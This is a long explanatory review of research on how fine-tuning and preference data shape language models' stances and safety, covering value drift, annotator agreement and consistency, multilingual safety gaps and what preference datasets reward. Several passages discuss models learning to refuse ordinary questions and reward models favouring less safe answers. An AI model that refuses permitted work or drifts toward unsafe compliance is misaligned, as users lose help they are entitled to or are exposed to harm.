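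The base models changed quickly during SFT, and the direction depended on the dataset. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration rose by 0.38, almost all of it in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. Alpaca exists to teach models to follow instructions and WildChat to record how people use them, and neither was assembled to teach a view on immigration.

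To look for the cause, Bhatia and colleagues picked out the training examples most similar to their test questions and classified them the same way. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% expressed support. The trained models had moved towards the most common stance in their examples.

However, "neutral" covers both refusals and balanced answers. Of the 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals or close to it, and only 38% set out several sides. If that sample is typical, about 45% of WildChat's examples on these topics decline to engage. A model trained on them mostly learns the reluctance that OpenAI had trained into GPT-3.5, so someone who reads the neutral share as even-handedness would misunderstand what had changed.

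The speed of the change also has to be judged against the size of the datasets. The WildChat set contained 255,751 training examples, and the model was trained on it three times, so the first 9% of training covered nearly 70,000 examples. Alpaca had fewer than 47,000 in total. Because the datasets differ in size as well as content, the experiment can't show that content alone explains why one moved the model further.

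A model's stance, like an annotator's choice, doesn't show the reasons behind it. The study gives good evidence that ordinary example answers change which side a model takes, but it gives much less evidence about the reasons the model would apply in a new case.

### What preference training changes afterwards

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on preference data from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF), DPO, and SimPO, which is similar to DPO but doesn't use a reference model. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift".

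That wording is too strong for some of their own figures, although preference training did move the models less than SFT on WildChat did. On UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 shift from SFT on Alpaca that the researchers treat as a real effect.

Their explanation for the smaller changes is still convincing. If the chosen and rejected answers both support immigration and the chosen one is clearer, training rewards clarity without favoring a different stance. The researchers compared the two answers in each pair and found that the difference in stance, which they call the "value gap", was usually very small in both datasets. Most pairs differed mainly in length, tone or style.

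They then widened the gap on purpose. For 9,453 prompts, they had a large Qwen model write one answer supporting a position and another opposing it. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other version it was always the rejected one. For Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat, the share of answers taking the chosen side changed as follows:

| Method | Immigration, support chosen | Immigration, opposition chosen | Abortion, support chosen | Abortion, opposition chosen |
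|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

With the same preferences, DPO changed the model greatly and PPO barely changed it. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and confirmed that giving the penalty a smaller weight (λ) allows larger changes. They also suggest that DPO mainly strengthens stances the model already holds and moves it only partway towards others. The immigration results are compatible with this, but on abortion DPO raised opposition by 0.90, close to a complete reversal. PPO also had a larger effect in another of their runs, where it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54.

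Preference training can change a model's stances a lot if the chosen and rejected answers differ in stance. In two widely used datasets, the answers mostly don't, and SFT has the larger influence by default. Bhatia and colleagues mention a later post about Google's Gemini that reports a similar pattern for safety.

### Olmo 3 became safer, then less safe

A larger study of Olmo 3 in 2026 seems to contradict this. Other researchers gave the same test to five successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model: the base model, then the versions after SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning.

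The test had 43,960 requests. Each involved an implicit choice between two of 265 values, so an answer might favour, say, "goal orientation" at the expense of "trauma responsiveness". A language model rated how far each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6, and the value with the higher rating counted as the winner. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results to give every value a score and a rank. Reward models use the same formula to compare answers.

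The model's ranking of values changed most during the instruction round of SFT and during DPO. It changed less during the reasoning round, and least during reinforcement learning, probably because that stage used only tasks with checkable answers. After SFT, which included safety datasets such as WildGuard, values like "age & developmental appropriateness" ranked higher. DPO, the preference training stage, partly undid what the safety examples had taught. Those values fell again, while values like "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" rose, and safety ranked low in the final model.

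Much of this movement came from models' tendency to refuse. For many values, the answer that favours them most is a refusal. A model can show great respect for "intellectual property rights", for example, by declining to reproduce a text. The researchers calculated how often a refusal was the most favourable answer for each value, and the result correlated with the rankings of many leading models. The correlation was strongly positive for Anthropic's Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The rankings of 265 values may therefore largely reflect how readily a model refuses. In a version of the test without refusals, the correlation weakened but didn't disappear, so a broader difference in caution probably affects the rankings as well.

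The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider refusal. Bhatia and colleagues measured which side a model takes on public controversies, but two answers can take the same side, or neither, and still differ in how much help they give. The preferred answers in a dataset could take almost the same stances as the rejected ones but be considerably more compliant, and DPO would then make the model more compliant without changing its politics. Nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs came from a rule that ranks one model's answers above another's, so any consistent difference in caution between those two models would have become part of the training signal.

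The figures from *Value Drifts* offer some support for this reading. In the three topics where the paper tabulates the effect of UltraFeedback, the neutral share fell under all three methods, by 0.05 to 0.24. If many neutral answers from a WildChat-trained model are refusals, preference training may have made these models less likely to refuse too. This remains a guess, because the researchers didn't separate refusals from balanced answers at that stage.

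Further runs on Olmo 3 show that training a model to prefer the safer of two answers can make it less safe. Researchers trained the SFT version with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones. The model's safety probably fell because the chosen answers were still far less safe than what Olmo 3 would have written by itself.

### Languages and harms that the examples leave out

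If a few hundred examples can change how a model treats a class of requests, it matters a good deal which classes the examples cover. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Few researchers have built multilingual safety data for training rather than testing.

A dataset that lists many languages may contain very little in some of them. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined what 20 datasets contain in Hausa, Swahili and French. They checked each language separately, comparing the descriptions with the methods sections and the publicly downloadable files. Some material that other publications described as native was machine-translated from English. One Hausa dataset was advertised as having 17,150 labelled tweets, but its makers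 never released them. A Swahili resource with 101,014 labelled items combined three corpora that the researchers had already counted.

The natively written Hausa and Swahili data come mostly from Twitter and mostly concern hate speech and insults. Onuoha and colleagues found nothing originally written in either language on self-harm or sexual content, though some adapted or translated material exists. French has better coverage, including a set of about 900 natively written requests, each labelled as concerning a global or a local harm. PolyGuard, which has 1.91 million examples in seventeen languages, includes French but neither Hausa nor Swahili.

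Translation quality also varies. One team used the same process to translate its material into both African languages. Its safety policies, which define what counts as harmful, scored 93.3 for translation quality in Swahili but only 66.4 in Hausa, below the team's own threshold. The sample conversations scored 97.0 in Swahili and 93.3 in Hausa, so machine translation into Hausa can work.

This audit is limited because a single person graded each language within a dataset, the comparison covers only three languages, and many of the datasets are used to test models or train moderation tools rather than to train chatbots. Large companies may have better private data, but outsiders can't check that, and smaller developers have to work with public collections.

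There is evidence that models behave worse in these languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found that safety training in English carries over unreliably to other languages, with more unsafe answers in those with fewer resources. This affects even people who mean no harm. In one cited case, a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The review also points to causes besides a shortage of safety examples, including too little pretraining text and the model's failure to connect what it learned in English to other languages. Adding safety examples alone might therefore not be enough when a model barely understands the question.

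The studies in the review disagree about how well translation works as a remedy. One team found that translating text into English and then checking it for toxicity works better than using multilingual classifiers for most languages with few resources. Another team, which built a moderation tool for Singapore, found that naively translated training data made the tool worse, while data with local harm categories and local mixtures of languages made it better than commercial alternatives. Both findings are plausible, because an insult or a threat is often still recognizable after translation, but a translated English dataset covers only the harms that someone thought to include in the English original.

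Regional harms are the clearest example of what English safety data can miss. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) cites earlier work on Chinese models that identified risks missing from English benchmarks, such as politically sensitive subjects and culturally specific misinformation. Medical risks can be missing too. An English collection may warn against household chemicals sold in American shops but contain nothing about a remedy well known in a particular region, and a native speaker who only translates the collection won't add it.

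English safety data also has gaps. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), two well-known safety test sets contain unusually many openly alarming words. Many harmful requests don't contain such words. Suppose a man writes, "Dad has good days and bad days now. How do I get the house signed over on a good one?" He may be following a solicitor's advice to wait until his father can understand the papers, or he may be taking advantage of his father. An annotator working through a list of harms might label this as financial crime or as no harm at all. Neither label records that a good answer would raise whether the father wants this and has someone independent to advise him.

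## The people who judge answers and what their judgments measure

About 40 contractors wrote example answers and compared outputs for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For WebGPT, an earlier model that searched the web before answering, OpenAI used 56 contractors, who usually had at least an undergraduate degree. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that five of them supplied about half of the data.

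*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic recruited experienced US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Anthropic selected people who wrote well and had varied conversations with the model, guessing that they would also be good judges. When it later compared the workers' choices with those of its own researchers, the choices matched only about 63% of the time.

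These accounts are more than four years old, and the companies may recruit very differently now. Chalkidis found that recent documents disclose little about this, so outsiders often can't check where today's annotators live, what they know about a subject like dementia, or what instructions they follow.

### What 73% agreement means

OpenAI's early projects reported similar rates of agreement. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and WebGPT's 73%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported 72% agreement among annotators and 73% among researchers. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

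Two annotators can agree 73% of the time for very different reasons. Suppose everyone would, on reflection, prefer the same one of two answers to the daughter, but each annotator chooses the wrong one 16% of the time. Any two annotators then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but the annotators are unanimous on only 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest because they care about different things. Any two of them also agree 73% of the time. Collecting more votes would correct for the mistakes in the first case but wouldn't settle the disagreement in the second.

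The summary project provides weak evidence about which is more realistic. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which would be expected if some of the disagreement was error. But outvoting an annotator who had a real objection could have the same effect. Agreement also varied widely with the task and the person, from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

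OpenAI checked whether InstructGPT suited people who hadn't helped to train it. It hired a second group of annotators from the same two vendors, without the screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the first group. This is some evidence that the screening didn't create the agreement, but contractors from the same vendors are a narrow test of whether other people share the first group's preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment, had already warned that if the same people train and judge a model, a good result shows that training fitted their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the developer cares about.

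### How guidelines change what a choice means

Annotators rarely judge answers by their own preferences alone. For the 2019 experiment, OpenAI taught Scale AI's workers the task with written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made.

InstructGPT's instructions show how much such guidance can matter. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, annotators were told to put helpfulness first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator could therefore reward an answer in one phase and mark it down in the other without changing her views. Even if she thinks it wrong to medicate people in secret, she might follow the training instructions and pick the brisk guide to crushing the tablets because it does what the daughter asked. The preference data would then record this choice as her own preference,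 although it reflected the developer's decision to put helpfulness first.

Anthropic gave its workers more freedom, but told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. The team thinks this is why its models became somewhat more honest. The rule applies to what the assistant tells the daughter. Each worker still has to decide how much it matters that the daughter would be deceiving her mother.

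In the BeaverTails project, Ji and colleagues trained annotators towards a shared standard over two months. At first the workers disagreed about how correct an answer has to be to count as harmless, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers blamed overly simple criteria. They accepted a batch of labels only if checks showed at least 90% agreement, and agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The workers probably learned what the researchers wanted, since their opinions on gun control are unlikely to have converged in two months.

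None of this is a fault if the annotators' role is what Coyne calls extension. Clear guidelines also let people criticise a rule openly, whereas the private views of 40 contractors would be hard to discover. But a high agreement rate among people who follow the same guidelines is weak evidence of how widely people share the values in them.

### 1,500 people without guidelines

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38.

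Each participant first completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something that people around them disagreed on. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. The model with the highest rating continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn for the participant to rate. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated answers.

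People's backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about. Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region, and older people discussed elections more than younger people did. Still, people with very different backgrounds often asked the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants sent nearly identical messages asking "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that people's ratings differed even when they asked the same thing and received the same answer, so differences in topic don't fully explain the disagreement.

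The models' ranking also depended on which group of people judged them. Compared with the overall ranking, one of Meta's Llama models fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 participants, the rankings varied so much that the top ten models had similar chances of ranking first.

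The experiment most relevant to the critics' argument simulated small panels that each picked one model for everybody. In the US sample, all-male panels tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by mixed panels of the same size. Compared with a representative panel's choices, the models picked by panels of 100 white participants were better for the population as a whole but worse for non-white participants. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the white panel and missed that its choices were worse for non-white participants. Even the most popular model in the US sample was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the answers.

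These panels chose among finished models, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's behaviour would change if a different group supplied its training data. That depends on the reward model and the optimisation as well as on the ratings.

PRISM is also less global than "75 countries" suggests. About 99% of its text is in English, and its participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated, partly because the researchers wanted UK and US samples large enough to match the census. Of the participants from the Middle East, 94% were from Israel. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer preference dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and lacking variety in values. The PLURAL team has an obvious interest in saying so, but Kirk and colleagues themselves concede most of the criticism about Western countries.

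### Who rates a request as harmful

Most safety datasets have too few ratings of each item to show whether different groups of people judge safety differently. If three people rate a conversation and the only older woman among them objects, nobody can tell whether other older women would object. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) therefore collects many ratings of each conversation with a chatbot, along with the raters' gender, age and racial or ethnic group, and keeps the whole spread of votes instead of a single label. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes the DICES raters as demographically balanced and says they judged harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. With data like this, researchers can test whether two ways of combining votes would give different safety labels, and which groups the difference would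 affect.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to requests instead of conversations. To get borderline cases, they had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 existing prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and selected 150 of the versions, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred people in the US then each rated all 150 for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper part of the range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm.

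People who had experienced more abuse online, or who used social media more, tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal participants tended to give lower ones. These effects were small. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits included, while features of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that traits couldn't have explained much of the total, because the requests were chosen to differ so widely. Even so, a panel that matches the census on age, education and politics might not match the population's views on harm, because two people with the same profile can disagree about the daughter's tablets as much as two people with different profiles.

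The ratings also suggest which harms people notice. Requests connected with self-harm, crime or harm to children scored higher, while those connected with psychological or social harm scored relatively low. Annotators may therefore worry more about a dangerous dose than about the mother's trust in her daughter, and a model trained on their labels would probably learn the same emphasis.

### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

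If traits explain so little, some of the remaining disagreement may reflect individual values. Some may also come from people who had no settled view and answered only because the task required it. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have neglected the second possibility, and that they need to ask whether responses are preferences before asking how to combine them.

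They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked the same people the same political questions at different times, the answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and made one up to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later work found that adding a "don't know" option can greatly change survey results.

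Psychologists have found that people construct some preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, a person may choose option A over option B but give B the higher rating. People also respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. They illustrate each with a case from PRISM in which one person gave different scores to the same answer:

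| Type of response | What the person rated | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion to report | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
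| Measurement artefact: something went wrong in the rating task | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, here one that is still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

The Kanye West case is the most similar to the daughter's. A neutral reply can reasonably seem balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which impression the person has first. Similarly, the same annotator might judge the answer that sends the daughter to a pharmacist as careful one day and unhelpful another.

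Annotators may also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each may rate consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference. Their disagreement would look like a conflict of values even if they valued information and comfort equally.

### Testing the theory on PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where a participant had rated the same reply from the same model to the same message more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

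These proportions don't show how common each type is in preference data, because the researchers examined only cases they had already found inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether they could imagine someone having a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved content the researchers considered value-laden, which is very little evidence about the judgments that matter most to their argument.

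Some of PRISM's "repeated" ratings may also come from a single screen. After the opening turn, participants saw two replies from the same model together, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. Giving one of two identical replies 100 and the other 50 is still odd, but it doesn't show that a person's opinion changed over time. Participants may just have felt they had to pick one.

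The paper's figures for how often PRISM participants were inconsistent are also hard to reconcile. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items, yet Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median participant gave conflicting scores in 56% of similar pairs. An appendix counts almost 44,000 similar pairs, so the second figure probably comes from a much larger pool. PRISM participants usually rated several models' replies to the same message, and that pool may include many pairs of different replies, which participants could score differently without being inconsistent.

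The PluriHarms test is cleaner in this respect because each participant rated each request once. The researchers identified seven pairs of similar requests and judged that three were the same request in different words. In those three, 71% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

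A single researcher judged the two reactor requests to be equivalent. Participants rated the first an average of 15 points higher than the second, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't. But it's hard to think of a difference that would justify a gap of 100 points. Large gaps were also much more common for the reactor pair (24%) than for a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). Most people know little about boron controls, so participants may have had to rely on how alarming the words sounded.

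Both datasets use scales from 0 or 1 to 100, while most preference data consist of choices between two answers. Someone whose score for an answer moves by 20 points between ratings may still prefer it to the alternative every time. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders add noise. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these datasets because the more widely used ones rarely have the same person judge the same thing twice, so the test cannot be run on them.

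### What happens when the inconsistent annotators are removed

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6% of the requests and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points.

"Inconsistent" has a different meaning here than in the earlier tests. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or harm to children. For each person and theme, they then calculated

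inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of the person's ratings)

where the random sets are the same size as the theme. A ratio of 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings in general, and a lower ratio means that they vary less. Most people had ratios below 1, which suggests that their ratings had some structure.

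But requests within a theme are supposed to get different ratings. Participants in PluriHarms gave an average rating of 28 to a question about how a middle school records its students' grades, and 86 to one about what makes children under 12 trust a stranger online. If both belong to a theme about children, someone who distinguishes between them will have a higher variance in that theme, and so look less consistent, than someone who rates every request involving children at 90.

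The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Because the halves are about equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that inconsistency makes labels more lenient. That could be true, but someone who rates whole themes near the top of the scale gets both a higher average and a lower ratio, which counts as more consistent. The way consistency is measured may therefore produce part of the difference.

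The 18.6% comes from a simulation. For each request, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and labelled the request as harmful or not by majority, with 50 as the threshold. The label changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two, although only the first corresponds to removing inconsistent annotators.

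Even 11.3% is hard to generalise. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests, where a few different votes can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues report no comparison with removing half of the annotators at random, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The simulation does support the more modest claim that a safety label based on five people can depend a good deal on which five they are.

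Filtering by this measure could also remove people with unusual but considered views. An annotator might see little wrong with hiding vitamins in a parent's food but regard hiding sedatives as close to assault. Her ratings within a theme about health might run from 5 to 95, and the filter could drop her for making the kind of distinction that a good answer to the daughter depends on. The remaining annotators would on average see more harm in the requests, so a model trained on their labels might refuse more. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and their case for checking annotators' responses doesn't depend on it. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent, so developers couldn't use those traits to screen out inconsistent annotators when hiring.

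They report that the inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks, and vary with the content and wording of a request. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, though it could explain some of it.

### How much the noise matters for training

Annotators who choose at random do limited damage to a reward model. Suppose answer a scores one point more than answer b, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people pick a over b 73% of the time. If 30% of annotators have no opinion and choose at random, that share falls to about 66%. The reward model then learns a gap of about 0.67 points instead of 1, but still ranks a above b. With the same KL penalty, though, the smaller gap keeps the finished model closer to its original behavior.

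Systematic effects are worse because if an alarming word or a confident tone sways most annotators in the same direction, the wrong answer can win, and more votes will only make the error look better supported. This is the strongest part of the argument by Ghafouri and colleagues, and the reactor example hints at how such errors could occur in safety labels.

They concede that annotators probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and such cases make up a good deal of ordinary preference data. They also regard picking a over b in 75% of contexts as a real but weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. Their doubt therefore applies mainly to close calls about contested matters, which is also where people most want to know whose values a model has learned.

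A developer could measure the problem fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation task would cost another $250. Repetition would expose people who answer at random, but it can't detect a mistake that someone makes every time. In an example from a small survey the researchers ran, a person living in Geneva asks where to get help for ageing parents who keep falling, and the model suggests the local "Area Agency on Aging", a kind of organisation found in the United States. An annotator who doesn't know this could rate the answer highly every time and pass any test of consistency.

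## What preference datasets contain and what they leave out

An annotator can judge only the answers she sees. She may know a lot about dementia care and have firm views on deceiving a parent, but if both answers to the daughter explain how to crush tablets, the annotator can only pick the better explanation. What preference data show about values therefore depends on who judges the answers, what the requests are, and how the answers to each request differ.

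### One value per conversation

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to count the values in preference data. They drew up seven categories of value from 120 articles in journals of philosophy, ethics and the social study of science. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with the one value that seemed dominant. When all five labelled the same 200 conversations, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

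| Value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

The two largest categories, information seeking and wisdom, mostly describe what a user wants from a chatbot. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and one about which branch of the US military has the most personnel counts as wisdom. People use chatbots to look things up, so these categories would be large in almost any realistic sample. Obi and colleagues may still be right to worry that a model can't learn the many sides of justice from so few examples.

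Giving each conversation only one label also leaves many values uncounted. The daughter's message would probably be labeled information seeking, because she wants immediate practical help. The count would then omit her mother's autonomy, which falls under justice and rights, and her mother's health, which falls under well-being.

A label also doesn't indicate which side an answer takes. In one conversation that Obi and colleagues filed under civility and tolerance, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests changing the definition of a woman. The label fits the topic, but the answer is intolerant, and the annotator chose it. The researchers cite it as an example of unethical content among the preferred answers.

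They then trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on Anthropic's full dataset, counting chosen and rejected answers separately. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen items and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice made up 1.76% of both. The audit therefore shows which values come up in the conversations, but not which ones raters preferred.

The figures may be nearly identical for a technical reason. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each item, and the two versions of a conversation in Anthropic's data are the same until the last reply, so in longer conversations it may have processed the same text twice. Bhatia and colleagues compared the answers in each pair and found a small gap in stance, which is better evidence that chosen and rejected answers often express similar values.

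For WebGPT, the researchers classified each question together with the first of its two answers, whether or not annotators had preferred it. The third dataset, a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, contains example answers instead of comparisons. Justice made up 0.04% of the WebGPT data and 0.17% of the Alpaca data. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are mainly Western and that a different list of values would give different results.

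### When both answers agree

A little algebra shows why the difference between the answers matters so much. Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features: c, how much attention an answer pays to the mother's consent, and h, how clear its practical advice is. Each feature has a weight:

r = w_c·c + w_h·h

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two scores:

r(a) − r(b) = w_c·(c_a − c_b) + w_h·(h_a − h_b)

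If both answers address consent to the same extent, the first term is zero for any value of w_c. The annotator's choice is then equally probable whether addressing consent raises, lowers or doesn't affect the reward model's score. Asking more annotators wouldn't help estimate w_c. Neither would collecting a thousand such pairs, even if both answers raised consent in half of them and neither did in the other half, because the difference would still be zero in every pair.

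The same limit applies to real reward models, although they don't have two neatly separated features. This limit is one factor that could let the differences Christian and colleagues found between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models persist after training on the same data.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use this point to examine datasets. They call the ways paired answers differ a dataset's *measurable* preferences, because annotators can express a preference only about those differences. They call the differences that predict annotators' choices the dataset's *expressed* preferences.

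### Finding the differences without a list of values

Obi and colleagues had to decide in advance which values to look for. Movva and colleagues avoid this with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complicated data using a few recurring features. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An embedding model converts each answer into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how they differ.
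2. The autoencoder learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for an average pair. Because it can use so few at once, it does best when each feature corresponds to a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as bullet points against paragraphs.
3. To name a feature, the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs in which it is strong and ask what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with its actual values.
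4. A regression estimates how each feature affects the annotators' choices.

The regression has a familiar form:

P(a over b) = σ(k + m·z + g·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and k is a constant. The coefficient m is the feature's effect when length stays the same. The researchers convert m into a change in the predicted chance of winning, which is easier to interpret.

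The first three steps don't use the annotators' choices, so a developer could run them before paying anyone to compare answers. If no feature relates to respect for the people affected, that is a warning, though not proof, that the comparisons may convey little about it. The 32 features can't cover every consideration, and one that matters in a few conversations about dementia is unlikely to get its own feature.

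The features capture much of what drives the choices. On average, their improvement over guessing is about two thirds as large as a trained reward model's. In one dataset, annotators had explained some of their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly selected inactive features. These are correlations, though, so an annotator may choose an answer for one reason while the feature that predicts her choice reflects something else.

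### Jokes, refusals and sustainability

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Some preferences were common to all of them, such as a liking for direct, relevant answers, but most depended on the dataset. The table gives a few of the effects, in percentage points:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in chance of winning |
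|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definitive opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
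| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Preference datasets can disagree even about jokes. A flippant joke in place of substantive advice raised an answer's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. It lowered the chance in Anthropic's data. Both preferences may be reasonable, since a Reddit reader may want entertainment, while Anthropic pays workers to reward helpful answers. But developers often combine such datasets, and standard reward models cannot represent the disagreement.

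The conflict over refusals is more serious. The researchers examined the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with unsafe answers. Users overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. LMArena users vote on responses to their own requests, so a vote against a refusal may mean only that the user didn't get what they asked for.

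A reward model trained on the LMArena votes picked the right answer on only 8.9% of safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Reversing the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest raised this to 46.2%, with no detectable loss on other tests. If the voters' choices have authority in Coyne's sense, the developer is overruling them by reversing their votes, but removing a known distortion is easier to defend if the votes are only evidence about which answers are helpful.

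The 34-point fall for sustainability may not mean that the annotators cared little about the environment. Three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the request. Someone who asks for a birthday menu, for example, may not want advice about packaging. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to give lower scores to responses that bring up sustainability, even where it matters.

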